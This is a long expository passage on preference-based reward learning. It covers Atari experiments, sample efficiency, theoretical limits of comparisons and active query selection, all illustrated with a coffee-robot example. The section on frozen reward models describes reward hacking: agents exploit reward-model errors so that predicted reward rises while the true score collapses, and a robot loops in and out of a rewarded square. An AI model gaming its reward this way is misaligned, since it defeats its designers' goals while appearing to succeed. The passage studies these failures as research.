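Agents trained on the learned reward played better than the average demonstration in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, where the demonstrator had a lot of room to improve. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for Enduro and Pong. In Beam Rider, Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even an agent trained on the true reward fell far short of the demonstrator, so a better reward model alone would not have been enough to match the demonstrator.

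A weak demonstrator can also hold the agent back. In Enduro, agents did worse with demonstrations than without them, because the loss kept pulling the policy towards the expert's mediocre driving. Gradually removing that loss term helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, automatically marking every demonstration clip as better than the agent's did harm, because the expert never used the best tactic, tunnelling through the bricks and bouncing the ball behind them. This labelling assumes that the demonstrator performs well, an assumption that ranking was supposed to remove.

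Human answers beat simulated ones only in Beam Rider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, perhaps because a 1.7-second clip often contains no point being scored. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised dying, although the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Mistaken answers hurt performance there further. Rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier, so it seems hard to predict whether a judge's well-meant hints will help.

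### What happens when the comparisons stop

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model can be reused. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated, even though having a good reward from the first step should make the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. There, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking.

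The errors had presumably been there all along. The comparisons had corrected the ones the first agent ran into, but a new agent explored differently and ran into others. Ibarz and colleagues add that the learned rewards tracked the true score closely across spans of 1,000 steps but less closely across spans of 25, which leaves room for exploitation in games where an agent can gain from badly timed rewards.

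The loop can repair such an error in the coffee robot. Suppose the reward model gives +1 each time the robot enters the square in front of the desk. This fits the owner's recorded trips, because the robot entered that square once on every good delivery. A new policy learns to step in and out of the square indefinitely. In a clip of six moves it enters the square three times, while a clip of a proper delivery shows it entering once. The reward model therefore gives an 88 per cent chance that the owner will prefer the stepping. The owner prefers the delivery, which adds 2.13 to the loss instead of the 0.13 that the predicted answer would have added. Confident mistakes like this one affect the next fit most. The more the policy uses the trick, the more often it appears in the clips the owner compares.

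If the owner had ranked the trips once and left, the stepping would never have appeared in a comparison. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all the simulated answers at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. T-REX's reward for Pong, fitted to a single ranking of lost games, also favoured long games without a winner.

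This weakens the case for methods that rank only once, such as T-REX and D-REX, but doesn't refute them. T-REX clearly surpassed its demonstrators in several games with a fixed reward, and Ibarz and colleagues describe no comparable collapse in the other six games they tested. But T-REX scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two of the three games where a fixed reward failed even after thousands of comparisons. It could plausibly have scored zero because the policy exploited the learned reward, because the reward was poor, or because the search failed. Anyone using a one-off ranking should at least watch what the trained policy does and be ready to add comparisons and retrain.

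Continuing to collect comparisons during training also has limits. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the learned reward was frozen, but in most of their runs the judge was a program that compared clips by their true score, not by how good they looked. Scores also dipped temporarily while comparisons continued, especially when some answers were wrong. In Seaquest, no version of the method produced an agent that surfaced the submarine for air. The extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game, and the comparisons did not show how much more a rescue was worth than a hit.

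### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Most later work keeps the loop and tries to get more out of each answer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes that many later methods have adopted.

Early in training, the robot twitches at random, and two clips of random twitching are hard to compare and give little information. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period in which the robot earns reward for novelty, with no human input. The reward in each state is the logarithm of the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far, so the reward is higher where the robot has rarely been. When a person starts comparing clips, they already show a variety of movements.

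The second change lets the program reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen learning algorithms that discard experience after each update, because stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps all its experience and recalculates the stored rewards each time it refits the reward model. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward after 1,400 simulated answers. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers.

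*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways to get more training data from the same answers. The reward model predicts answers for pairs that nobody has judged, and the program treats a prediction as a real answer if the model gives it a probability of at least 99 per cent. The program also crops the judged clips to slightly different lengths and starting points and keeps the original answers, assuming that these small changes would not alter a person's preference. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 simulated answers to match training on the true reward, compared with 2,500 for PEBBLE. Neither technique adds information about the goal, and if the model gives a high probability to a wrong prediction, training on it reinforces the error until a real answer contradicts it.

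Recordings of bad behaviour can also replace some answers. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on this data before asking any questions. Adding this step to PEBBLE, SURF and two related methods on nine tasks significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments with simulated answers and never significantly harmed it. The method relies on random behaviour being close to the worst possible. A coffee robot moving at random will also cross a lot of harmless floor, which the reward model would initially rate as low as the rug.

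*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough guess at the reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and uses comparisons only to learn a correction. The guess can come from an engineer, a language model or inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations, so the method is a natural way to combine imperfect demonstrations with later comparisons. Of the three sources, demonstrations gave the weakest results on most of the robot-arm tasks, because the learned reward was unreliable away from the recorded behaviour. On one task, the method reached 100 per cent success even when the guess had its sign reversed. When 10 per cent of the simulated answers were wrong, a standard method succeeded 16 per cent of the time on a button-pressing task, compared with 99 per cent when it also had an engineer's guess.

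*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes how the robot gathers the behaviour to be compared. The program learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans towards situations that look either rewarding or uncertain. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it learned faster on average than earlier methods, again with simulated answers to the comparisons.

### Who gave the answers

The number of comparisons used has fallen a lot since 2017, but most of the low figures come from experiments where a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons instead of a person.

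| Method and task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 | The researchers |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 1,133–6,800 | Mostly simulated, some contractors |
| Lee and colleagues, walking and running | 400–1,400 | Simulated |
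| Lee and colleagues, robot arm | 2,500–50,000 | Simulated |
| Lee and colleagues, backflip | 50 | The researchers |
| Park and colleagues, walking and running | 100 or 1,000 | Simulated |
| Park and colleagues, opening a window | 400 | Simulated |
| Cao and colleagues, robot arm | Up to 5,000 | Simulated |
| Cao and colleagues, opening a window | 400 | Five volunteers |

The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip is large but hard to interpret, because in both cases the researchers were teaching their own system and nobody measured the quality of the flips on a common scale. Another of PEBBLE's human tests gives better evidence for the value of human judges. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's official reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, the researchers got the walker to use both legs. A simulated comparer using the official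 reward would not have marked down the one-legged walk.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that human answers would be ideal but say they make evaluation slow and hard to quantify. That is a fair reason to compare algorithms using simulated answers, but it doesn't tell us how many answers an ordinary user would have to give. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of the field's papers from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

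Recent papers include more human tests, most of them small. Muslimani and Taylor ran a study with 16 people and report that their method also worked with human answers. The five volunteers who judged clips for Cao and colleagues taught the window task faster with the rough initial guess than with PEBBLE alone. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so their answers were probably closer to simulated ones than unaided judgements would be. *LEMUR* (2026) trained a set of policies for two people, one who wanted a running robot to move fast and one who wanted it to move calmly and with little effort. Each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes. Both were co-authors, and the paper describes the test as showing feasibility rather than how non-experts behave.

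The most direct recent comparison of human and simulated answers used fixed recordings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with simulated ones across seven datasets. Four people with no robotics background judged the robot-arm clips, and their answers worked about as well as the simulated ones. The largest gap was on one walking-robot dataset, where the score was 108 with simulated answers and 91 with human ones. These results fit the 2017 finding that human answers are usually a little less useful than simulated ones. Because the recordings were fixed, the study didn't test whether a non-expert watching a policy train would notice it exploiting the reward.

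## How many comparisons are needed in principle?

The experiments described so far used from a ranking of 12 episodes to 50,000 simulated answers. Those amounts worked in particular tests, but fewer might have been enough. Mathematical analysis gives some limits, but they depend on assumptions about the reward function and the judge that real tasks only partly meet.

### Counting the answers

An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. Twelve trips have about 479 million possible orders, which is more than 2^28, so no procedure is guaranteed to sort them with fewer than 29 comparisons. Comparing every pair would take 66. The coffee robot's owner could get close to the minimum by adding one trip at a time to a sorted list, comparing it first with the trip in the middle, then with the middle of whichever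 half it belongs in, and so on until its place is found. This takes at most 33 comparisons.

These numbers are for an owner who answers consistently. If the owner gets one answer in ten wrong on every kind of pair, each answer carries about 0.53 bits, and sorting the trips reliably takes at least about 54 answers.

But the owner wants a reward function, which may not require a full ranking. Twenty answers could single out the right reward function from a million candidates if each answer eliminated half of those left. Real weights vary continuously, so it is more useful to ask how quickly the answers narrow the range of possible weights.

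### Each answer as a cut

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write w for the list of weights and Φ(τ) for the feature totals of trajectory τ, so that the return is w · Φ(τ). A preference for j over i then means

w · (Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)) > 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so the answer rules out the weights on the other side.

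The coffee robot has two weights, a for entering a square and b for the rug, so each plane is a line and each candidate reward function is a compass direction. The owner's first answer required b < 2a, which leaves 180 of the 360 degrees. The second required a < 0, which narrows the range to a wedge of about 27 degrees, or 7 per cent of all directions. Every reward function in the wedge ranks the clean 8-square route above the route across the rug, so narrowing it further would not change the choice of route.

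Brown and colleagues call the volume of the remaining set the reward ambiguity, and limit the size of the weights to keep the volume finite. In the D-REX paper, they proved that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy. A total ranking includes the information that the optimal policy beats every other policy, so it imposes all the same cuts, and it adds cuts from the order of the rest. Watching an expert choose the best of three routes, for instance, does not reveal whether the second-best route is nearly as good or far worse, which a robot would need to know if somebody blocked the best one. But no person could rank every possible policy.

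They also show that if each cut removes half of the remaining volume, k cuts leave 2^(−k) of it. Removing 99 per cent then takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 cuts, so seven are enough.

### Why seven answers are not enough

The derivation assumes a finite set of candidate weights and that a random cut is equally likely to eliminate each one, however close it is to the true weights. In fact, the probability that a random plane separates two directions is proportional to the angle between them. A candidate 90 degrees from the true weights has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each cut. One 18 degrees away has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each cut and a 48 per cent chance of surviving all seven.

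The table corrects for this, assuming the planes' directions are uniformly random. The last column gives the half-angle of the cone, centred on the true weights, that contains 1 per cent of all directions.

| Features | Average volume left after 7 random cuts | Half-angle of a 1 per cent cone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.8° |
| 3 | 6.3% | 11° |
| 10 | 1.7% | 47° |

With two features, the average volume left after k random cuts is 1/(k + 1), so removing 99 per cent takes 99 cuts rather than seven. With ten features, the estimate of the volume is much better, but a small volume no longer means an accurate reward. Even if the last 1 per cent were a round cone centred on the true weights, it would include weights 47 degrees away from them, which could easily rank two routes in the wrong order.

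The volume of a narrow cone in ten dimensions is proportional to the ninth power of its angle, so halving the angular error takes about nine halvings of volume. A cone with a half-angle of 6 degrees occupies about one part in five billion of the full set, which is 32 halvings. Reaching it would take only about 32 comparisons if every answer halved the remaining set, but a random plane seldom passes through a narrow cone. Most late answers would therefore only confirm what earlier ones had established, unless someone chose questions that split the remaining candidates.

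Real trajectory pairs are not random cuts through the space of reward weights. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling such cuts is infeasible, and offer recordings with added noise as a practical substitute. A ranking of 12 whole trips yields 66 inequalities, but the 11 between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. The feature differences between trips also span at most 11 dimensions, so with 50 features, at least 39 independent directions in weight space would be unconstrained.

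Randomly drawn pairs can also miss the feature that matters most. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. Lava had by far the largest penalty, but two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, and many comparisons therefore gave little information. Emergency stops, where a person halts the agent partway, worked better in that test because people stop an agent just before it enters the lava.

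### Comparisons against other kinds of feedback

Larian and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do, because each of the others amounts to a restricted comparison. An optimal demonstration implies that one trip is at least as good as any other from the same starting point. A correction implies that the improved trip is better than the robot's own from the same start, and a stop implies that halting is better than carrying on. Someone who can compare any two trips can express all of this and can also rank two bad trips.

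The proofs assume that the reward is linear in known features, that every answer is correct, and that the judge eventually compares every pair. They also assume that at least one comparison adds information that the other kind of feedback does not imply. This last assumption seems reasonable for most tasks, but the word "strictly" in the result comes largely from it.

The order of the feedback types changed when there were few questions. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random and measured the size of the set of weights still consistent with them. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every number of pieces, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more. A single demonstration is so informative because it implies a comparison between the chosen action and every alternative in each state visited.

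That advantage depends on the demonstrator acting optimally. The coffee robot owner's first trip crossed the rug, and treating it as better than the clean 14-square trip would require b ≥ 2a, the reverse of what the owner prefers. That cut would remove the true reward function and keep wrong ones. For the imperfect demonstrators that ranking methods are meant for, the test therefore gives no reason to prefer demonstrations.

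### When answers are noisy

With errors in the answers, a single comparison can no longer eliminate anything for certain, and the number needed rises much faster with the accuracy required. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the standard Bradley–Terry fit for a reward that is linear in d known features. After n comparisons, the error is, with high probability, at most about

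constant × √(d / n).

Doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed, and halving the error quadruples it. The theorem does not give the value of the constant, so the owner cannot use it to tell whether to expect 200 comparisons or 20,000.

The error in this formula is how far off the predicted differences in return are, on average, over the pairs that the judge compared. If none of those pairs differ in rug squares, the fitted weight for the rug could take any value without affecting the error. The error could then be very small even for a robot that drives across the rug.

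Zhu and colleagues proved that, because of this, the usual procedure of fitting a reward and then maximising it can fail. In cases they constructed, the resulting policy stays at least 0.1 short of the best one on average, however many comparisons the judge makes. The failure comes from options that the judge has hardly ever compared. If a route wins its only comparison because the judge made a mistake, it gets the highest score the fit allows, and the robot then takes it every time. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic version of the fit, which lowers the scores of behaviour that is rare in the data. The resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover good behaviour well enough. T-REX makes no such adjustment, though methods like *TROFI* that penalise unfamiliar actions have a similar effect.

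### Coverage of good behaviour

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a bound that makes coverage explicit. They consider tasks of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed set of n recorded pairs with noisy answers. Leaving out approximation errors and the constants of the choice model, their pessimistic algorithm finds a policy whose return falls short of the best by at most about

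H² × √(C / n).

The coverage number C compares how often the best policy and the recorded behaviour take each action in each state at each step. C is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. Suppose the best coffee route goes through a certain doorway at the fifth step, and one in 20 recorded trips does the same. Then C is at least 20, and the owner needs at least 20 times as many comparisons as with perfect coverage. If no recorded trip does this, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

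This condition is hard to meet when learning from poor demonstrators, because their recordings contain little of the best behaviour. The bound therefore can't explain T-REX's successes in Breakout and Space Invaders. Zhu and colleagues' version is easier to satisfy because it needs coverage of features, not of individual states. If the recordings show the robot both on and off the rug, a route through an unvisited room can still get a sensible score. Ren and Xie note that a weaker condition of this kind could replace theirs.

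Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of comparisons needed by up to 16 if the acceptable shortfall stays the same. If the owner accepts a shortfall that grows in proportion to the length, the factor is four. The constants left out of the formula could also be large, because comparisons between very different returns provide little information about the size of the difference. When two returns differ by 10, the Bradley–Terry model already makes the judge's answer almost certain, so the answer would be nearly the same if they differed by 20.

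Some of this data requirement appears unavoidable. Ren and Xie proved that learning from one noisy total score per recording can require on the order of H⁴/ε² recordings for a shortfall of ε, even in a task with two actions, predictable outcomes and good coverage. With a reward label at every step, the corresponding lower limit is H³/ε². They proved the H⁴ limit only for scores, but comparisons carry less information, so it would be surprising if they generally needed less data.

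Everything above also assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie consider the case where an attempt succeeds only if every step does, and the data show only whether the attempt succeeded. With 20 steps, any method may need more than 260,000 recorded attempts to get the expected shortfall below one eighth. Comparing attempts by that criterion would not obviously help, since any two failures would tie.

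No algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage if it uses only comparisons of behaviour from a fixed starting policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons such an algorithm needs grows with both the coverage term and the dimension. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this limit because the compared behaviour moves closer to good behaviour.

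### Which pairs make a fixed number go further

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, relate the number of comparisons needed to two properties of the data. The first is the margin, which is the difference between the true scores of two options. A wide margin reduces the number needed because a moderate error in the fitted scores will not reverse the order. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the relevant options to one another. If the owner never compares an upstairs trip with a downstairs one, and each trip gets its own separate score, no number of answers will show which floor is better. Scoring trips by features that both floors share can link the two groups.

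They tested this on four public collections of comparisons between written responses, training a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each. They then evaluated all four models on the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four collections.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
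| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on the same number of comparisons got between 18 and 26 per cent of the test pairs wrong, depending on the collection. Four collections are too few to establish how much of this difference comes from margin and connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. Connectivity alone does not reliably predict accuracy. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

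### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains no matter how many questions the judge answers. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much remains for several kinds of comparison. In the table, "Bradley–Terry errors" means the judge's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| What the judge compares | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Pieces of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
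| Whole trips, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for transitions no trip can reach, and rewards that cancel along a trip |
| Pieces of any length, no errors | Scale, rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments more |
| Whole trips, no errors | At least scale, unreachable transitions and cancelling rewards |
| Gambles between whole trips, no errors | Scale, unreachable transitions and cancelling rewards |

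Rewards that cancel out don't change the best policy. For example, ignoring discounting, a bonus of 5 for entering a doorway and a penalty of 5 for leaving it don't change any complete trip's total, so the best route stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Rewards for transitions that can't happen matter only if the environment changes, for instance if somebody opens a door that was always locked.

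As the row on gambles suggests, comparing gambles could fill the gap that error-free comparisons leave. The owner could say whether a guaranteed slow delivery is better than a gamble with equal chances of a fast delivery and a spill. Enough such answers reveal how much worse a spill is, which a ranking of the three outcomes cannot do. However, the theorem assumes that people weigh the probabilities correctly.

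Ren and Xie point out that adding the same amount to every trajectory's return changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. Adding a constant to each step's reward is also harmless in their setting, because every trajectory has H steps. The coffee robot's trips differ in length, so the owner has to rule out such a constant by comparing trips, or pieces of trips, of different lengths.

Comparisons in a single environment can also leave part of the goal undetermined. If no trip in the owner's house involves stairs, no number of comparisons there can reveal the weight on stairs. Larian and colleagues proved more generally that whenever a second environment allows differences in features that the first does not, some wrong reward function fits every possible answer in the first and fails in the second. A few comparisons in a different house might fix this.

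### When the choice model is wrong

All the results on noisy answers assume that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. Other models of choice lead to different conclusions about what comparisons can reveal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a regret model identifies the reward better than the usual model based on summed rewards. In a regret model, people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. The regret model has this advantage only if people actually judge clips that way.

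Pukdee and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fit still converges to the version of it closest to the judge's real choice probabilities. Closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The divergence is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often the judge compares each one, so the fitted model depends on which pairs the judge is asked to compare.

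Suppose a judge prefers trip A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives the trips equal scores. If nobody asks the judge to compare A and C, the fit ranks A first and C last, and predicts that the judge will choose A over C 84 per cent of the time, although the judge would actually do so only 30 per cent of the time.

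Pukdee and colleagues measured the error caused by a wrong choice model in a simulation with 16 items. They trained one model on answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another on answers altered so that no scores could fit them. With 128 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the first model and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. By then both models were approaching the same scores, so most of the second model's remaining error came from the wrong choice model, and more comparisons could not have removed it.

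## Which comparisons should a person be asked to make?

Random questions become less informative as answers accumulate, so a program can save the coffee robot's owner time by choosing the question it calculates will be most informative. Researchers call this active learning. The calculation is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. It is harder when the reward is a neural network, and in that case random questions have often worked as well as chosen ones.

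### Keeping a belief about the reward

The program starts with a belief, which gives every candidate set of weights w a probability. It shows the owner a pair of trips. After the answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an owner with those weights would have answered that way:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w.

It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and chooses the next pair.

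Suppose two equally likely candidates remain. Either the owner minds trips across the rug or cares only about speed. The program shows a short trip across the rug and a longer one that avoids it. An owner who minds the rug would choose the longer trip 95 per cent of the time, and one who cares only about speed would choose it 5 per cent of the time. If the owner chooses the longer trip, the probability that the rug matters rises from 50 to 95 per cent. A second such answer would raise it to 99.7 per cent. No candidate's probability ever falls to zero, so later answers can correct a mistake.

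In practice, the program works with a sample of candidates instead of a complete list. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used 100 sets of weights drawn from the current belief. Finding the best sequence of questions is also too hard to compute in general, so the program usually takes a greedy approach, picking the best next question and ignoring the ones after it.

### Volume removal and its flaw

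The best question to ask depends on how we measure a question's value. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose the question that removes the most volume from the set of candidate reward functions. A candidate that gave the owner's actual answer a probability of 95 per cent loses 5 per cent of its own probability. The volume removed is the total loss over all candidates, before rescaling.

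Sadigh and colleagues' program constructs new trajectories that obey the physics of the system, instead of picking from existing recordings. In a simulated driving task, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct trajectories. They also gave a bound on the number of questions needed and tested the method with people.

Let p be the probability that the owner will choose the first trip, averaged over the program's belief. The expected volume removed is then

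1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest, at one half, when p is 50 per cent, so the program favours questions whose answers it cannot predict. But Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the owner the same trip twice also achieves the maximum. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent, so every candidate loses half its probability, and rescaling then restores the earlier belief.

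Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this is partly because the search for a query usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the true one. The method still tends to produce pairs that people can hardly tell apart. If a household robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the program might have a person compare 4.9 with 5.1.

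### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query that is expected to reveal the most information about the weights. They wrote this quantity as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a 50/50 choice, 0.29 for a 95/5 choice and 0 for a certain one. H(answer) is the program's uncertainty about what the owner will choose. The other term is the owner's uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the choice would be even to someone who knew the true weights. A good question is hard for the program to predict but easy for the owner to answer.

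The table applies both measures to four possible questions, using the same two equally likely candidates. Each percentage is the chance that the owner chooses the trip named first.

| Pair of trips | If the rug matters | If only speed matters | Program's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean trips of equal length | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
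| Long clean trip or short trip across the rug | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Short clean trip or long clean trip | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Clean trip or equally long trip touching the rug | 95% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 40% |

The owner's choice between the long clean trip and the shortcut across the rug gives 0.71 bits of information, while a choice between two equal clean trips gives none because the owner would be picking at random. Volume removal scores these two questions equally, and it ranks the equal clean trips above the pair in the last row, from which the program would have learned something. Information gain is zero, its lowest possible value, when the same trip is shown twice. It takes about as much work to compute as volume removal.

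The theoretical guarantees for both methods are weaker than they first appear. Greedy volume removal removes nearly as much volume as the best possible sequence of questions, a result that *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) still cites in its favour. But a program that showed the same trip twice in every question would meet that standard perfectly and learn nothing. The 2019 paper claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, under which a greedy program would need about three times as many questions as the best sequence to gain 95 per cent as much information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues acknowledged that information gain has no such guarantee. The claim relied on each extra question adding less than the one before, which need not hold when each question depends on earlier answers.

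### Tests with simulated and real people

In the 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random reward functions for each of four tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. The program chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories. In all four tasks, the estimated weights approached the true ones faster with information gain than with volume removal. Letting the simulated users answer "about equal" helped volume removal, but it remained slower than information gain.

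The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers when information gain was used to choose the questions, especially early on, though only slightly fewer than with random questions. They answered according to the choice model the program assumed, which favours a method that relies on predicting how sure the person will be.

The user study is therefore more informative. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 about a real robot arm. For each task, a person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen them. They rated how easy each choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart among these questions, and the difference was statistically significant for driving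 and tossing.

In those two tasks, Bıyık and colleagues then showed each person one trajectory optimised for each of the two learned rewards. On a 7-point scale, people significantly preferred the trajectory optimised for the reward learned through information gain (p < 0.05), so the easier questions also led to a better result. However, participants had first ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers, which an ordinary user would not usually do. The researchers also compared the two ways of choosing questions only with each other, not with random questions.

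Information gain depends on a correct model of the person. If the owner finds it hard to judge how close a trip came to the rug, but the program models this judgment as easy, it will overestimate how much it can learn from questions about the rug. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

### When to stop asking

Measuring a question's value in bits also lets the program decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, also in bits, which might reflect how long it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. The program asks the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and stops when that difference is negative for every available question.

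Suppose a question must give more than 0.3 bits to justify the effort the coffee robot's owner spends answering it. The question about the shortcut gives 0.71 bits, so it is worth asking. After the owner answers, the program assigns one candidate a probability of 95 per cent. Another question of the same kind would then give only 0.17 bits on average, and the other pairs in the table would give less, so the program stops after one answer.

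Nobody knows in advance how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by finding when further questions stopped improving the learned weights for 100 simulated users. They then tested it on 100 other simulated users, and the program stopped close to the best point in every task. A real user's true weights are unknown, so the cost would have to come from simulations or judgement. The experiments also set a higher cost for pairs that differed in several features at once, since a pair that differs mainly in one feature may be easier to interpret.

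The 2019 paper includes a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but only for lists of questions fixed in advance. Suppose the owner answers without errors and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. There is a 10 per cent chance that the owner minds one of two rugs, with each equally likely. Asking the owner to compare a short trip over both rugs with a long trip that avoids them reveals whether the owner minds either rug. This question is worth 0.47 bits, and no other single question is worth more, so the program stops.

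It could instead ask that question and follow it up only if the owner minded a rug. Learning which rug would then give a full bit. This plan gives 0.57 bits on average, for an average effort of 0.55. The advantage is small, and the rule is still a sensible approximation, but the rule can stop the questions too early.

### Starting from demonstrations

A program that starts with no idea of the reward may spend its early questions finding out things that one demonstration would have shown. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore combined the two in a method called DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task, and the program uses the demonstration to form its initial belief:

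initial belief in w ∝ exp(β × return of the demonstration under w).

The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. Most of the later simulations used 0.02. At that value, if one candidate reward function gives the demonstration a return 10 points higher than another does, it starts out only about 1.2 times as likely. The program then refines these probabilities with comparisons, which the original version chose by volume removal.

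Palan and colleagues also kept the demonstration as an option in each question, alongside two new trajectories. If the person preferred one of the new trajectories, it replaced the demonstration in the next question. This ensures that at least one option is reasonable, which matters when a robot has many joints and the search for good questions often produces two poor trajectories.

Bıyık and colleagues published more detailed tests in 2020. In simulation, they measured how many questions a program without a demonstration needed to match DemPref given one demonstration and 10 questions. The program needed 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for the robot arm.

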